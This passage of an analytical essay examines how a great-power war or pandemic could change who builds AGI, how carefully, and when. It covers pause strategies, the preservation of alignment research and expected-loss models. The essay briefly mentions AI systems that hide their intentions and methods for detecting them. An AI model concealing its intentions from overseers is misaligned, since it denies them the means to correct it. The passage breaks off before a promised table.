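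Four out of 74 is about 5 per cent. If each of 36 isolated communities had that chance of developing democracy, there would be about an 86 per cent chance that at least one would. This fits OscarD's conclusion that a few dozen independent communities would probably include one with democratic elements. But that community would also have to come out ahead of all the others. If democracies made up only 5 per cent of communities, each would need to be 19 times as likely to win as a typical non-democracy for a democracy to have an even chance of winning. Faster growth alone would probably not give them that advantage.

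Democracy could be far more common than this if survivors remember it. OscarD expects that if rebuilding took decades or centuries rather than thousands of years, people in countries such as Australia would remember democracy's value and want it back. The 74 civilisations are a poor guide in that case, because most of them had no knowledge of elections. Memory seems a better reason for optimism than economic growth, although memory fades the longer recovery takes.

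OscarD also offers an argument for MacAskill's side, but isn't sure it works. In a world that had never had democracies, nobody would think to ask how often history produces them. People who ask this question therefore live in histories with more democracy than average, so we should expect a new run of history to produce less.

### Would survivors have worse values?

People in every period tend to think their own values are unusually good. OscarD suggests that the Romans probably congratulated themselves on their moral progress too. This is a reason to doubt that a new civilisation would have worse values than ours, but OscarD thinks the direct case for recent moral progress is strong enough to outweigh it. If today's values are better than average, survivors' values would probably move back towards the average, though not necessarily all the way, because people would pass on much of what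 they believed before the war, such as the view that slavery is wrong.

The struggle to survive could also change which values are common. Ruthless people might do best in the first months by seizing food. But OscarD expects that over several years, communities whose members cooperate well would do better than armed loners, and leans towards thinking cooperative people would have the advantage overall. The wartime studies that Bauer, Blattman and colleagues reviewed fit this, except that the extra cooperation may extend only to members of one's own group. Survival could therefore favour groups that are kind to their members and hostile to everyone else, and a government with such values might build an AGI that served only its own people.

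Survivors might also learn from the disaster to be careful with dangerous technology. According to OscarD, MacAskill considered this in a footnote and thought the effect would be small. OscarD agrees, and adds that the surviving countries could instead become more suspicious and combative toward each other.

These arguments leave it uncertain whether values would improve or decline, though they don't make the two equally likely. OscarD expects values to be roughly similar after a collapse but allows for some return towards a lower average. This is a milder version of MacAskill's view, and the two disagree mainly about how large the loss would be.

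Tomasik calls a severe setback a "roll of the dice", but he also thinks much of history may be inevitable. In his Center on Long-Term Risk essay, he doubts that slavery would have lasted forever if the South had won the American Civil War, though he expects that the modern world would be somewhat worse. He also suspects that advanced technology may require peaceful conditions. If so, any civilisation able to build AGI would already resemble today's in important ways, and a collapse would do less lasting harm.

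### If AGI came soon after the disaster

A civilisation whose values worsened after a catastrophe might build AGI before they recovered. David Denkenberger, co-founder of the food-security group ALLFED, argues in a reply to OscarD that even temporarily worse values could influence the values of AGI, which could then be locked in. He also thinks a damaged world could be more vulnerable to global totalitarianism, which might itself become permanent.

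How much a catastrophe changes who builds AGI depends heavily on how soon afterwards AGI arrives. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a democracy would have had a 70 per cent chance of building the first AGI, that a war reduces this to 40 per cent, and that the gap then halves every twenty years as countries recover. If AGI arrives five years after the war, a democracy is 25 percentage points less likely to build it than it would have been without the war. After twenty years the difference is 15 points, and after a century it is about 1 point.

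Most of OscarD's reasons for optimism require more time than the early case allows. A decade would be too short for societies with good institutions to outgrow those with bad ones, or for the Southern Hemisphere's democracies to build a chip industry. Whoever still had chips, electricity and researchers would build AGI, probably under a government that had taken emergency powers. The survivors would remember democracy well, but their leaders might consider it a luxury until the danger had passed.

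AGI is most likely to come soon after a disaster that leaves at least one leading AI country fairly intact. So a limited war between great powers could have more influence on AGI's values than a deadlier one that destroyed the chip industry everywhere. A severe pandemic might fall between the two. It would leave the data centres standing, but Eichengreen, Saka and Aksoy found that the loss of trust after epidemics lasted about two decades, which could affect a government that built AGI within that time.

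### If AGI came long after recovery

If survivors took centuries to rebuild, the first generation's fear and anger would probably have faded by the time anyone built AGI. The long-term effect would then depend on whether today's values and institutions are better than those a new civilisation would usually develop. MacAskill thinks they are, while Tomasik is more open to the possibility that any advanced civilisation would end up with similar ones. There has been only one industrial civilisation, so we can't settle the question from history.

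Democracy might return and disappear several times before AGI was possible. The state of democracy at the time of the war would then matter less than whether the survivors' descendants built AGI during a democratic period. Huntington's figures for 1942 and 1962 suggest that building it twenty years earlier or later could make a great difference.

A long recovery would also allow time for outside influences on the survivors' values. OscarD suggests stocking libraries that are likely to survive a catastrophe with important works on ethics. Books may convey moral arguments better than the practical skills of chipmaking, but someone would have to want to read them. A dictatorship could use the engineering manuals to rebuild industry and destroy the works on ethics.

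## Would extra time make aligned AGI more likely?

A catastrophe that delayed AGI would leave more years to prepare for it. Those years could be valuable if developers are on course to build AGI before anyone knows how to align it. The main objection is that the catastrophe would also harm the researchers and institutions that would use the extra time.

### The case for a setback

The forum post *What would we do if alignment were futile?* assumes, for the sake of discussion, that AGI is coming soon, that alignment is hard, and that current research is nowhere near a solution. It then lists two ways to avoid catastrophe, which are to speed up alignment research enormously or to delay AGI.

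*Preserving and continuing alignment research through a severe global catastrophe* proposes ways to keep theoretical alignment work going if a collapse delays AI development for decades or centuries. One commenter on it wrote that a nuclear war or severe pandemic might be one of the few remaining scenarios in which people could expect to survive AGI. The commenter's main reason was that AI development needs much more capital than alignment research, so a poorer world would slow AI development more. A smaller population would also have fewer AGI projects and less pressure to race.

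Sören Mindermann mentioned a similar view in his comments on Beckstead's GiveWell essay. He wrote that people who expect society and its institutions to be unready when AGI arrives might even see a catastrophe as the only path to a good outcome. He called that expectation debatable.

In his Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik lists "more time for reflection" as a possible silver lining of disasters, though he thinks people should oppose disasters even if they did help. Slower technology might allow more thought about its risks, but faster technology could also bring wisdom sooner and make dangerous projects easier to monitor. Prosperity also lets more people think about such questions and makes them less hostile to each other. He considers the overall effect very unclear.

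### State risks and step risks

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk comes from remaining in a vulnerable condition, and it grows with the time spent there. For example, the chance that a large asteroid hits the Earth is about twice as high over two centuries as over one. A step risk comes from a single transition, such as the creation of superintelligence. Its size depends on how well people manage the transition, and waiting reduces it only if they use the time to prepare.

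A delay therefore increases exposure to state risks in exchange for a possible reduction in the step risk from AGI. Bostrom doubted that faster progress in computer hardware was good, largely because he judged the state risks to be fairly low by comparison. Kenzi Amodei questioned that judgement in *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading group on the book, by appealing to the Great Filter, which is whatever prevents most planets from producing civilisations that spread through space. Astronomers see no sign of such civilisations, and a hostile AI is a poor explanation because it could spread through space itself after destroying its makers. The lack of such signs may therefore point to other dangers. However, the filter could also lie in our past, for instance if life rarely begins, and Tomasik suspects that most of the filter is there.

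Bostrom also argues that the order in which technologies arrive can matter more than when they arrive. An aligned superintelligence could protect people from engineered pathogens or weapons built with advanced nanotechnology. If those threats came first, people would have to survive them without its help and then face the risk from AI. He therefore recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, a policy he calls differential technological development.

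A catastrophe would be a crude way to change the order in which technologies arrive, and it might change that order for the worse. Making advanced chips requires a worldwide industry, while a skilled team can do dangerous work on pathogens in an ordinary laboratory. So a war that destroyed the chip factories might delay AGI by decades but biological weapons by only a few years.

### When a delay pays

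A simple calculation shows how much a delay would have to improve the odds. Let *a*₀ be the chance that AGI is aligned if nothing delays it, and *a*_D the chance after a delay of *D* years. Let *r* be the annual existential risk from everything other than AI. Suppose that aligned AGI would end these other dangers and that misaligned AGI would be an existential catastrophe. The delay then improves humanity's prospects if

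*a*_D × (1 − *r*)^*D* > *a*₀.

In other words, the gain in the odds of alignment must outweigh the risk that something else ends humanity's prospects first. The following table gives the odds that a delay of twenty years would have to achieve:

| Chance of aligned AGI without a delay | Other risk of 0.1% a year | Other risk of 0.5% a year | Other risk of 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.2% | 11.1% | 12.2% |
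| 50% | 51.0% | 55.3% | 61.1% |
| 90% | 91.8% | 99.5% | The delay cannot pay |

Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* imply an existential risk of slightly under 0.1 per cent a year from dangers other than AI, so in normal times even a small improvement in the chance of alignment would justify a delay. People who think alignment will probably fail need the smallest improvement to justify waiting, which helps to explain why the argument appeals to them. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) reaches the same general conclusion, that delay tends to reduce total risk if the risk from AI is high relative to all other existential risks combined, and to increase it otherwise.

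The columns with higher risks may be more realistic after a catastrophe. Beckstead points out in the GiveWell essay that even if scientific progress stalled, people could still use and spread existing weapons. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of researchers in a secret biological weapons programme. Another such programme would be more dangerous in a world that had lost much of its population and its hospitals.

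The catastrophe would also change who builds AGI and how carefully. Suppose that the chance of aligned AGI is 50 per cent, that twenty more years of research would raise it by 15 percentage points, and that a fiercer race and weaker oversight would lower it by 10, leaving it at 55 per cent. If other risks to survival total 0.5 per cent a year, the chance of surviving the twenty years and then building aligned AGI is 49.8 per cent, almost the same as the original 50. These inputs are invented, and different ones could easily make the delay helpful or harmful. The calculation also leaves out the deaths in the disaster and the chance that the disaster itself causes extinction.

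In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how long people alive today should want to wait before launching AGI. They face a large state risk of their own, since most will die of disease or old age unless AGI brings much better medicine. He assumes they have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 years after a successful launch. If an immediate launch had a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone and safety work cut that risk by a tenth each year, his basic formula gives a best wait of about nine years. If the risk started at 20 per cent, the best wait would be about eight months.

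These short waits follow from counting only the interests of existing people. Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations for later work, but notes that even very long delays could be worthwhile for them if the delays reduced existential risk. In one version of his model, doubling the death rate around the time AGI becomes possible modestly shortens the best pause. This suggests that hungry and sick survivors of a disaster might want AGI sooner.

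### Would safety work continue?

Beckstead doubted that extra decades would help much. In the GiveWell essay, he argued that it is very hard to prepare for technologies like advanced AI decades ahead, because people do not yet know what work will be needed or what others will leave undone. Preparation gets easier as the technology approaches. He thought the quality of the people and institutions in charge would matter whatever form the technology took, so he was more worried about damage to them than hopeful about the benefits of delay.

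Mindermann replied that extra time could improve people and institutions. In the best case, he wrote, survivors might have a few hundred more years in which society progressed as much as it has in the past few hundred, though he thought this fairly optimistic. Beckstead agreed that people and institutions would have more time to improve. But he saw no clear reason to expect a disaster to slow technology more than social progress, since it could interfere with whatever has driven both. His best guess was that civilisation was already on course to be reasonably well prepared.

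Much of their disagreement comes from that guess. Someone who shares it has little to gain from a delay and much to lose, while someone who expects the current course to fail has less to lose. Neither man had evidence about which kind of progress would recover faster. After the Second World War, Western Europe rebuilt its industry and democracies within about a decade, but with help from an undamaged United States.

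Beckstead wrote in 2015, when most researchers could only guess what advanced AI would look like. If AGI is now only a few years away, his point about timing is a stronger objection to a setback, because safety researchers may be entering their most productive period. A disaster would interrupt them just as they gained access to the systems most relevant to their work.

Bostrom builds a similar idea into his later models by dividing safety research into phases:

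- Before AGI is available, researchers can study only weaker systems and theory, so progress is moderate.
- For some weeks or months after it becomes available, progress is very rapid, because they can test the real system and use it to help with the work.
- Progress remains fast for perhaps another year.
- It then falls to about its earlier rate for several years, and finally becomes very slow.

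These rates are assumptions rather than measurements. If they are roughly right, a one-year pause just after developers reach AGI could help alignment more than several years of delay beforehand. A disaster that stopped AI development early would mostly add time before AGI, when alignment research is less productive. A later disaster might destroy the system that researchers needed to study, or the chips it ran on.

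The commenter's point about capital is partly right. A mathematician can work on alignment theory with paper and a modest computer, which aren't enough to train a frontier model. But much current alignment research consists of experiments on large models, so it also depends on chips and engineers. It also relies on a few donors, who could lose their money in a crash.

The loss of specialists could be harder to repair. There are few alignment researchers, and many work in the San Francisco Bay Area and London, likely targets in a nuclear war. Waldinger's study of German and Austrian universities found that losing scientists did far more lasting damage than losing buildings. The death or conscription of a few alignment teams could end whole lines of research and would leave fewer experienced people to train newcomers.

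The extra time would be most useful after a disaster that cut off new chips but left the researchers alive and the data centres running, as a blockade of Taiwan might. Safety researchers could then spend longer studying systems close to AGI while developers waited for more computing power. By the earlier estimates, the delay might be one to five years. But the remaining chips would become strategically important, and a government might reserve them for military projects.

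### Overhang

An overhang builds up when some ingredients of AI keep improving but a shortage of another prevents anyone from using them fully. Progress can jump once the shortage ends. Bostrom warns that if chips and algorithms improved during a pause in AI development, the advances that followed could be explosive and riskier than steady progress. People would also have had less chance to learn from living with weaker systems. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* also says that a hardware overhang or war could increase the risk from AI.

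Ideas could still accumulate after a disaster that stopped the chip factories, although chips would not pile up in the same way. Suppose power shortages shut down most AI data centres for three years while researchers tripled the efficiency of their algorithms each year. When the power returned, the same chips would provide 27 times as much effective compute as before. If a government then gave its largest project ten times its former share of chips, that project's effective compute would jump 270-fold. At the fifteenfold annual growth assumed earlier, that is about two years of normal progress in one step. The true figure would probably be lower, because researchers without chips could not test their ideas properly.

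After a collapse lasting centuries, the overhang would consist mostly of old knowledge. Researchers first tried to build learning machines in the 1950s, then spent decades on weak systems before they made powerful ones. Survivors' descendants could learn from books how modern AI worked before they had any advanced chips. Once they had enough computing power, they might move from simple programs to dangerous ones within a few years. They might also learn from the same books what was coming, an advantage the pioneers of the 1950s didn't have.

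### What alignment knowledge would survive

How much these descendants knew about alignment would depend on what people had stored and where. Most alignment research exists as digital files. Solid-state drives can lose data after a few years without power. Hard drives keep it longer, but their moving parts fail. As long as some region had electricity and working computers, people could easily copy the files to new devices, so a war that left part of the world functioning would probably not erase the research. A collapse that ended computing everywhere for several decades might erase it.

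*Preserving and continuing alignment research through a severe global catastrophe* suggests storing copies in several forms and gives rough lifetimes for each:

| Storage | Estimated lifetime | How people could read it |
|---|---|---|
| Printed paper | More than 500 years in good conditions | By eye |
| CDs | Perhaps 50 years | With a working computer and drive |
| DOTS, a stable kind of tape | 200 to more than 2,000 years | As printed text or digital data |
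| Arctic World Archive, a remote store | More than 1,000 years | Only after reaching and opening it |
| Microsoft's Project Silica | More than 10,000 years | With advanced equipment |

The figures come from the proposal's self-described shallow investigation. Paper seems the safest choice for a society without computers, which would have little use for the most durable medium on the list. Readers also suggested engraved metal, but one noted that cheap metals corrode and people tend to melt down expensive ones. The proposal recommends sending backup kits to many places so that no single fire or war could destroy them all.

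One commenter thought it would be much better to keep experienced researchers alive than to preserve only files, because newcomers may not be able to learn the researchers' intuitions from text. The proposal therefore includes havens where farming or fishing could produce enough surplus food to feed researchers while they worked. Researchers would move there before a disaster if the danger seemed extreme. This would be hard to organise, because somebody would have to predict the disaster and the community would have to turn away most of the people who wanted to join.

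Preserving alignment research would make aligned AGI more likely only if that research survived at least as well as knowledge of how to build powerful AI. At present it seems less likely to survive, because thousands of libraries hold printed textbooks on machine learning, while much alignment research appears only online. A society that recovered the textbooks without the papers would know how to make AI powerful but would have to redo the research on how to control it.

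Some alignment methods might be easy to rediscover. Developers now train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which makes the models more useful as well as better behaved, so anyone rebuilding AI would have a commercial reason to try something similar. Methods for detecting a system that hides its intentions are less immediately profitable, so they might be rediscovered much later. Today's methods also might not work on AGI at all, in which case saving them would help less than saving the record of what had failed.

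### A slowdown by agreement

People who want more time for safety research can seek it without a disaster, as Dario Amodei did in September 2026 when he called for a coordinated pace of AI development. An agreed slowdown is meant to keep researchers, laboratories and regulators in place so that they can use the time. Other dangers would stay roughly as they were. If those risks were 0.1 per cent a year, a two-year slowdown would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of aligned AGI from 50 to just over 50.1 per cent.

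A deliberate pause can also come at the right moment. Bostrom finds the greatest benefit in a short pause once AGI is possible but before its full release. He describes three main ways to arrange one:

- The leading developer spends some of its lead on extra precautions. This needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up, but current leads amount to a few months at most.
- A government orders a moratorium. It could last longer, but it might exempt military projects or give officials too much power.
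- Several countries agree on a prohibition. This could cover military projects too, but without strict inspections some countries might cheat, and with them the ban could become permanent.

He also mentions a more limited deal in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle.

Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong, and some of them apply more strongly to a disaster. A pause might cause a recession and make people see the world as a fight over limited resources, which a famine would do far more directly. It might push AI work into the military, where outsiders have less oversight, and a war almost certainly would. A pause would also prolong exposure to other dangers, which a disaster would probably also make worse.

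Other problems are specific to deliberate pauses. People who stopped too early and saw no benefit might refuse to stop again when it mattered. A company or country could also cheat on an agreement, but it could not evade the loss of a chip factory, so in that respect a disaster could enforce a delay better than a treaty. But a disaster would not slow everyone equally. The least damaged power could continue while its rivals rebuilt, without having promised anyone to be careful.

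## How can these indirect effects be put into a model?

A catastrophe's effects on chips, money, rivalry, oversight, values and time matter in the long run because they change the chance that AGI turns out well. An analyst can summarise them as one number, the rise or fall in that chance, and compare it with the chance that the disaster kills everyone. Nobody knows how large the change would be, but a model can show how large it would have to be to matter and which other assumptions affect the answer.

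### A simple model

Let *h* be the yearly chance of a disaster at least as bad as a global catastrophe, and *a* the yearly chance that somebody builds AGI. If neither changes over time, the chance that the disaster comes before AGI is

*h* / (*h* + *a*).

This is because in any short period the chances of the two events are in the ratio *h* to *a*, so their chances of coming first are in the same ratio.

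Let *e* be the share of these disasters that cause extinction. Let *g*₀ be the chance of a good outcome from AGI if no disaster comes first, and *g*₁ the chance after a disaster that humanity survives. The expected losses are then:

- indirect loss = *h*/(*h* + *a*) × (1 − *e*) × (*g*₀ − *g*₁)
- direct loss = *h*/(*h* + *a*) × *e* × *g*₀

Suppose, for illustration, that *h* is 0.3 per cent, that 1 per cent of disasters cause extinction, and that a disaster that humanity survives cuts the chance of a good outcome from 60 to 50 per cent.

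| AGI expected in | Chance that a disaster comes first | Indirect loss | Direct loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2.9% | 0.29 points | 0.02 points |
| 30 years | 8.3% | 0.82 points | 0.05 points |

The indirect loss is about 16 times the direct loss in both cases, because *h* and *a* affect the two equally. Someone who expects AGI soon should therefore estimate both losses as smaller but keep the same ratio. With these inputs, the two losses would be equal if the probability of a good outcome fell by only 0.6 percentage points.

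The ratio is much more sensitive to the share of disasters that cause extinction. If that share were 10 per cent, the indirect loss would be only 1.5 times the direct loss, and if it were 0.1 per cent, the indirect loss would be more than 160 times as large. The indirect loss hardly changes between these cases, so a very large ratio may only mean that extinction is very unlikely.

The effect on AGI could also be zero or positive. The next table keeps the other inputs and assumes that AGI is expected in 30 years:

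| Odds of a good outcome after a survived disaster | Indirect effect | Total effect, including extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.82 points | −0.87 points |
| 59% | −0.08 points | −0.13 points |
| 60% | None | −0.05 points |
| 65% | +0.41 points | +0.36 points |

In the last row, the possibility of a disaster improves humanity's long-term prospects. The model's result therefore depends on the sign of an effect that researchers still dispute. The calculation leaves out the deaths the disaster would cause, so it does not show that such a disaster would be good.

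Constant rates are unrealistic, but assuming them makes little difference here. If AGI were certain to arrive in exactly ten years, the chance of an earlier disaster would be 3.0 per cent instead of 2.9. The choice of *h* matters more. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict*, a guide from a careers organisation, counts about two great-power wars a century over the past 500 years, or a 2 per cent chance each year. At that rate, the world would have had only about a 20 per cent chance of going the 80 years since the Second World War without one. The guide therefore allows for the possibility that such wars have become rarer, and estimates a 45 per cent chance of one over 77 years, or roughly 0.8 per cent a year.

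Most of those wars would be too small to count as global catastrophes. The guide also lists Metaculus forecasts, including one from March 2023 of an 11 per cent chance of global thermonuclear war by 2070, or about 0.25 per cent a year. The illustrative 0.3 per cent is therefore plausible, though it could be several times too high or too low.

The model also treats the outcome of AGI as either good or bad. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against valuing the future this way, partly because different groups may divide its resources, and some may use them well and others badly. The formulas still work if *g*₀ and *g*₁ stand for the expected share of the best achievable future, rather than the odds of a good one. A war that led to a somewhat harsher but tolerable regime would then reduce *g*₁ slightly, whereas the simpler version would have to count that regime as either a complete disaster or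 no loss at all.

### Great-power war as a risk factor

In *The Precipice*, Ord measured a risk factor by how much lower total existential risk would be without it. For great-power war, the comparison is with a century in which the great powers do not fight. *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020) reports his estimate that great-power war effectively adds more than a percentage point to existential risk over the next century. This is much more than all natural risks combined or the 0.1 per cent he estimates for the direct risk from nuclear war.

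Ord's comparison can include the harm done by the fear of war, while the simple model covers only disasters that actually happen. If governments knew that they would never fight each other, they would have less reason to race for AGI or to hide their research.

*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that the figures in his book are meant to show only the right order of magnitude. They are also from 2020. Ord later recalled that he had described war between great powers in that decade as almost unthinkable, and wrote that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had since brought nuclear powers substantially closer to such a war.

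*Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* (poppinfresh, 2022) presents a more detailed model. Poppinfresh is the forum name of Stephen Clare, the researcher who also wrote the 80,000 Hours guide. He puts the chance of an existential disaster due to great-power war before 2100 at 1 to 2 per cent, and notes that this fits Ord's estimate, which he gives as a tenth of a total risk of one in six.

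Clare traces separate chains of events and estimates the chance of each step. In the chain that matters most, countries invent weapons even more destructive than nuclear ones, use them, and cause an existential catastrophe:

| Step | If there is no great-power war | If there is one |
|---|---|---|
| Countries invent such weapons | More than 50% | More than 50% |
| They use them | 5–30% | 30–70% |
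| An existential catastrophe follows | 0.1–15% | 0.5–25% |

The no-war column is there because countries might also use such weapons by accident in peacetime, so only the difference between the columns is due to the war. If, for example, the chance of invention were 60 per cent, and the later steps had chances of 15 and 3 per cent without a war and 50 and 5 per cent with one, the risk would be 0.27 per cent without a war and 1.5 per cent with one, so the war would add 1.23 percentage points.

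More than 99 per cent of the risk in Clare's model comes from future weapons, partly because of what he left out. He discusses how international tension could prevent cooperation and speed up dangerous technology, but he was too uncertain about the effect to include it. Tension might also encourage defensive technology, or lead countries to adopt more varied policies so that they do not all make the same mistake. Most of a catastrophe's effects on the race for AGI and on the oversight of AGI would be among those he left out.

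Clare includes the possibility that a war leaves one country able to lock in its values, but gives it a chance of only 1 in 10,000 if a war happens. He multiplies a 1 per cent chance of a worldwide totalitarian takeover by a 1 per cent chance that it becomes permanent, with no hope of different values anywhere. Readers who accept MacAskill's account of how AGI could preserve a regime would put the chance of permanence much higher. Raising it to 50 per cent would make the chance of lock-in after a war 1 in 200. With Clare's 35 per cent chance of a serious war, this would add almost 0.2 percentage points to the total risk.

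Poppinfresh said that several academics who saw the model "kind of hated it". They pointed out that it lacks feedback, such as new weapons making countries more hostile, and omits smaller states that could start a war or build dangerous weapons. He agreed that it does not capture everything, and expected some of his probabilities to change by a factor of ten with more research.

80,000 Hours gives a wider range, 0.05 to 2 per cent, for the chance that a war this century seriously damages the long-term future. About half of this is the risk of extinction, and the rest comes from a guess that trajectory changes matter about as much. The estimate excludes wars that contribute to other disasters, for example by wrecking the cooperation needed to prevent an AI accident. The similarity of the three estimates is weak evidence that any of them is right, because they cover different risks and two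 come from the same person. Ord's covers every route, Clare's is almost entirely about future weapons, and the 80,000 Hours estimate covers only direct damage.

### Resilient foods compared with AGI safety

*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) compares spending on AGI safety with preparations to feed people resilient foods if smoke or ash blocked the sun. These foods need little or no sunlight and include mushrooms, seaweed, sugar made from wood, and protein from bacteria that live on natural gas.

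Their method is Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a range of results. They built two versions with the same structure. David Denkenberger chose the inputs for one, drawing partly on a survey of researchers who study global catastrophes, and Anders Sandberg chose his own for the other. These are the average values:

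| Input | Denkenberger's version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of nuclear war between the United States and Russia | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Loss of humanity's long-term potential if it happens | 42% | 7% |
| Share of this loss that research and planning would prevent | 30% | 20% |
| Yearly chance of a sudden 10 per cent fall in food production | 3% | 0.9% |
| Loss of long-term potential if it happens | 13% | 0.03% |
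| Share of this loss that research and planning would prevent | 30% | 30% |

The benefit of being prepared for one year is roughly the chance of each disaster multiplied by the loss and by the share prevented. In Denkenberger's version, this is 0.6% × 42% × 30%, or 0.08% of humanity's potential, for nuclear war and 0.12% for the smaller food shocks. The total is about 0.2%, which matches the paper's figure. Sandberg's version gives about 0.008%, nearly all of it from nuclear war. They agree fairly closely on how likely nuclear war is, but their estimates of the benefit differ by a factor of about 25, mainly because they disagree about the knock-on effects.

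For AGI safety, the model starts with the existential risk from AGI, which is roughly 5 per cent with average inputs. It assumes that about 500 people will be working on safety by the time developers build dangerous systems, and that doubling the total work would prevent 3 per cent of the bad outcomes. Each new researcher costs $6 million over a career and attracts others to the field.

Resilient foods came out ahead in both versions:

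| Spending on resilient foods | Cost-effectiveness relative to AGI safety | Confidence that it is more cost-effective |
|---|---|---|
| The next dollar | 400 times (Denkenberger), 100 times (Sandberg) | 98%, 99% |
| Average over the first $100 million | 20 times, 10 times | 92%, 97% |
| The 100 millionth dollar | 6 times, 4 times | 84%, 93% |

The next dollar is so cost-effective partly because the model assumes diminishing returns and the field had spent less than $1 million when the paper appeared. A companion model by the same team gave a closer result (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*). It gave 50 to 88 per cent confidence that spending about $40 million on preparing for a loss of industry would be more cost-effective than spending on AGI safety.

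These confidence figures cover only uncertainty about the inputs and assume that the model's structure is right. The survey behind Denkenberger's version is also weak. He and his colleagues sent it to 32 researchers and received eight answers, four from people affiliated with ALLFED, Denkenberger's group. Two of those four had co-written the paper. The survey also assumed that a nuclear war would do harm, because it asked only how much one would reduce humanity's potential. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge all of this and expect the survey's flaws to make resilient foods look better than they are.

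They tested how far they had to change the inputs before AGI safety became the better use of the next dollar. This required pessimistic values for three inputs in Denkenberger's version and five in Sandberg's. But they did not vary the inputs for AGI safety, some of which are just as doubtful. If doubling the work on AGI safety prevented 30 per cent of bad outcomes instead of 3 per cent, that work would be ten times as cost-effective. It would then be more cost-effective than the 100 millionth dollar spent on resilient foods, but still less so than the next dollar spent on them today.

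The comparison is also out of date. It assumed that AGI safety was receiving about $10 million a year and would eventually receive $3 billion in total. Manifund's tally for 2026 alone is about $1.85 billion. Under the model, this higher funding makes further money for AGI safety less valuable, unless recent progress in AI has also raised the risk or made safety research more productive.

A more basic problem is that the model treats nuclear war and AGI as independent, as though they occurred in what the paper calls "two separate universes". It does count worse values in AGI among the harms of a nuclear war, because the survey listed this as a possible reason for a loss of potential. But a war has no effect on the half of the model that deals with AGI, so it neither delays AGI nor makes safety research harder.

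AGI would also limit how long food preparations stay useful, because it might either destroy humanity or provide better ways to produce food. In Denkenberger's version of the model, the research is assumed to stay useful for 20 years on average, and in Sandberg's for about 75. If AGI has a constant 10 per cent chance of arriving each year, the expected useful period falls to fewer than nine years in Denkenberger's version and about ten in Sandberg's. This would reduce the benefit by more than half in the first version and by almost nine-tenths in the second.

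### What a war reveals about the world

The simple model compares the odds after a disaster with the odds in an average world that has none. But a world in which a war was about to break out is not an average world, even if somebody prevents the war. The economist Philip Trammell raised this problem for disasters that would end civilisation in a forum post, *Which World Gets Saved* (2018). He argued that the value of preventing such a disaster depends on what kind of world it would have ended.

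In Trammell's example, people may be growing steadily more peaceful, or they may always return to violence. An asteroid is equally likely to hit in either case, so deflecting one saves an average future. A final world war is much more likely if people always return to violence, so preventing one mostly saves violent futures. If those futures would contain more suffering than happiness, the war would prevent a worse outcome. Even if they would be good overall, they might be less valuable than the futures saved by deflecting asteroids.

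One reader thought people could largely ignore this. He argued that the long-run value of the future depends mainly on general facts, such as people's tendency to seek what makes them happy, and that a full analysis would probably support reducing all kinds of existential risk. Trammell agreed that it might, but wanted someone to do the analysis first.

How people prevent a disaster matters too. *Which world gets saved* asks how strongly success in making people more cooperative suggests that the saved world will go well. If better relations between the United States and China prevented a war, they would probably also make the race for AGI less fierce. If only a failed missile launch prevented the war, both governments might be as hostile as before.

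The same reasoning applies to disasters that people survive. Suppose that two-thirds of possible worlds are calm, with a 70 per cent chance of a good outcome from AGI, and the rest are hostile, with a 40 per cent chance. The average chance across all worlds is 60 per cent. Suppose also that a great war breaks out before AGI in 1 per cent of calm worlds and 10 per cent of hostile ones. Five-sixths of the wars then happen in hostile worlds. The worlds where war breaks out would have had an average chance of only 45 per cent without it.

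If the chance after a war is 35 per cent, the war has lowered it by 10 points, from 45. An analyst who compared 35 per cent with the general average of 60 would get 25 points, which wrongly includes the effect of hostility that existed before the war. The correction for this earlier hostility is unnecessary for a volcanic eruption, probably small for a natural pandemic, and largest for a war fought over AGI itself.

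The approach of AGI may also change the chance of war, as Cotton-Barratt argues. Suppose AGI will arrive in exactly ten years, and the yearly chance of disaster is 0.3 per cent for the first eight years but 3 per cent for the last two. The chance of a disaster before AGI is then about 8 per cent, compared with 3 per cent if the yearly chance had stayed at 0.3. Expecting AGI soon would then not be a good reason to ignore disasters that might come first. But most of the risk would come in the last two years, when developers were already close to AGI, so the analyst would also need to estimate separately how such a late disaster would change the outcome.

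### Overlapping effects and misleading averages

An analyst who estimates each route separately and adds up the results may count the same harm twice. One expert might say that a fiercer race would lower the chance of a good outcome by 6 percentage points, because developers would skip safety tests. Another might say that weaker regulators would lower it by 5 points, because nobody would make developers run the tests. If both have the same accidents in mind, the total could be as little as 6 points rather than 11. A safer method is to estimate the overall effect of the disaster first and then divide it among the routes. Alternatively, the analyst can take the routes in order and estimate what each one adds to those already counted.

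Totals for different dangers can overlap as well. Ord's estimate of about 10 per cent for AI already includes cases in which a war makes an AI catastrophe more likely, so adding his figure for great-power war would count those cases twice. Preventing the war and solving alignment might each be enough to avert the same catastrophe, so the amounts of risk each could remove may add up to more than the total risk.

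Severity causes a different problem, because an estimate for the average catastrophe could describe an event that hardly ever happens. In the data on 95 wars that 80,000 Hours uses, for example, the median war killed 8,000 people in battle, while the average was 334,000 because a few enormous wars account for most of the deaths.

The two versions of the resilient foods model show how much can depend on assumptions about severity. A 10 per cent food shortfall does almost a third as much long-term damage as a full nuclear war in Denkenberger's version, and less than a two-hundredth as much in Sandberg's. Even Sandberg's version assumes that deadlier disasters do more lasting harm, but a limited war that left data centres working could affect AGI development more than a deadlier one.

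A model that uses the same figure for every disaster hides these differences. The following table uses invented numbers and assumes that the odds of a good outcome would be 60 per cent without a disaster:

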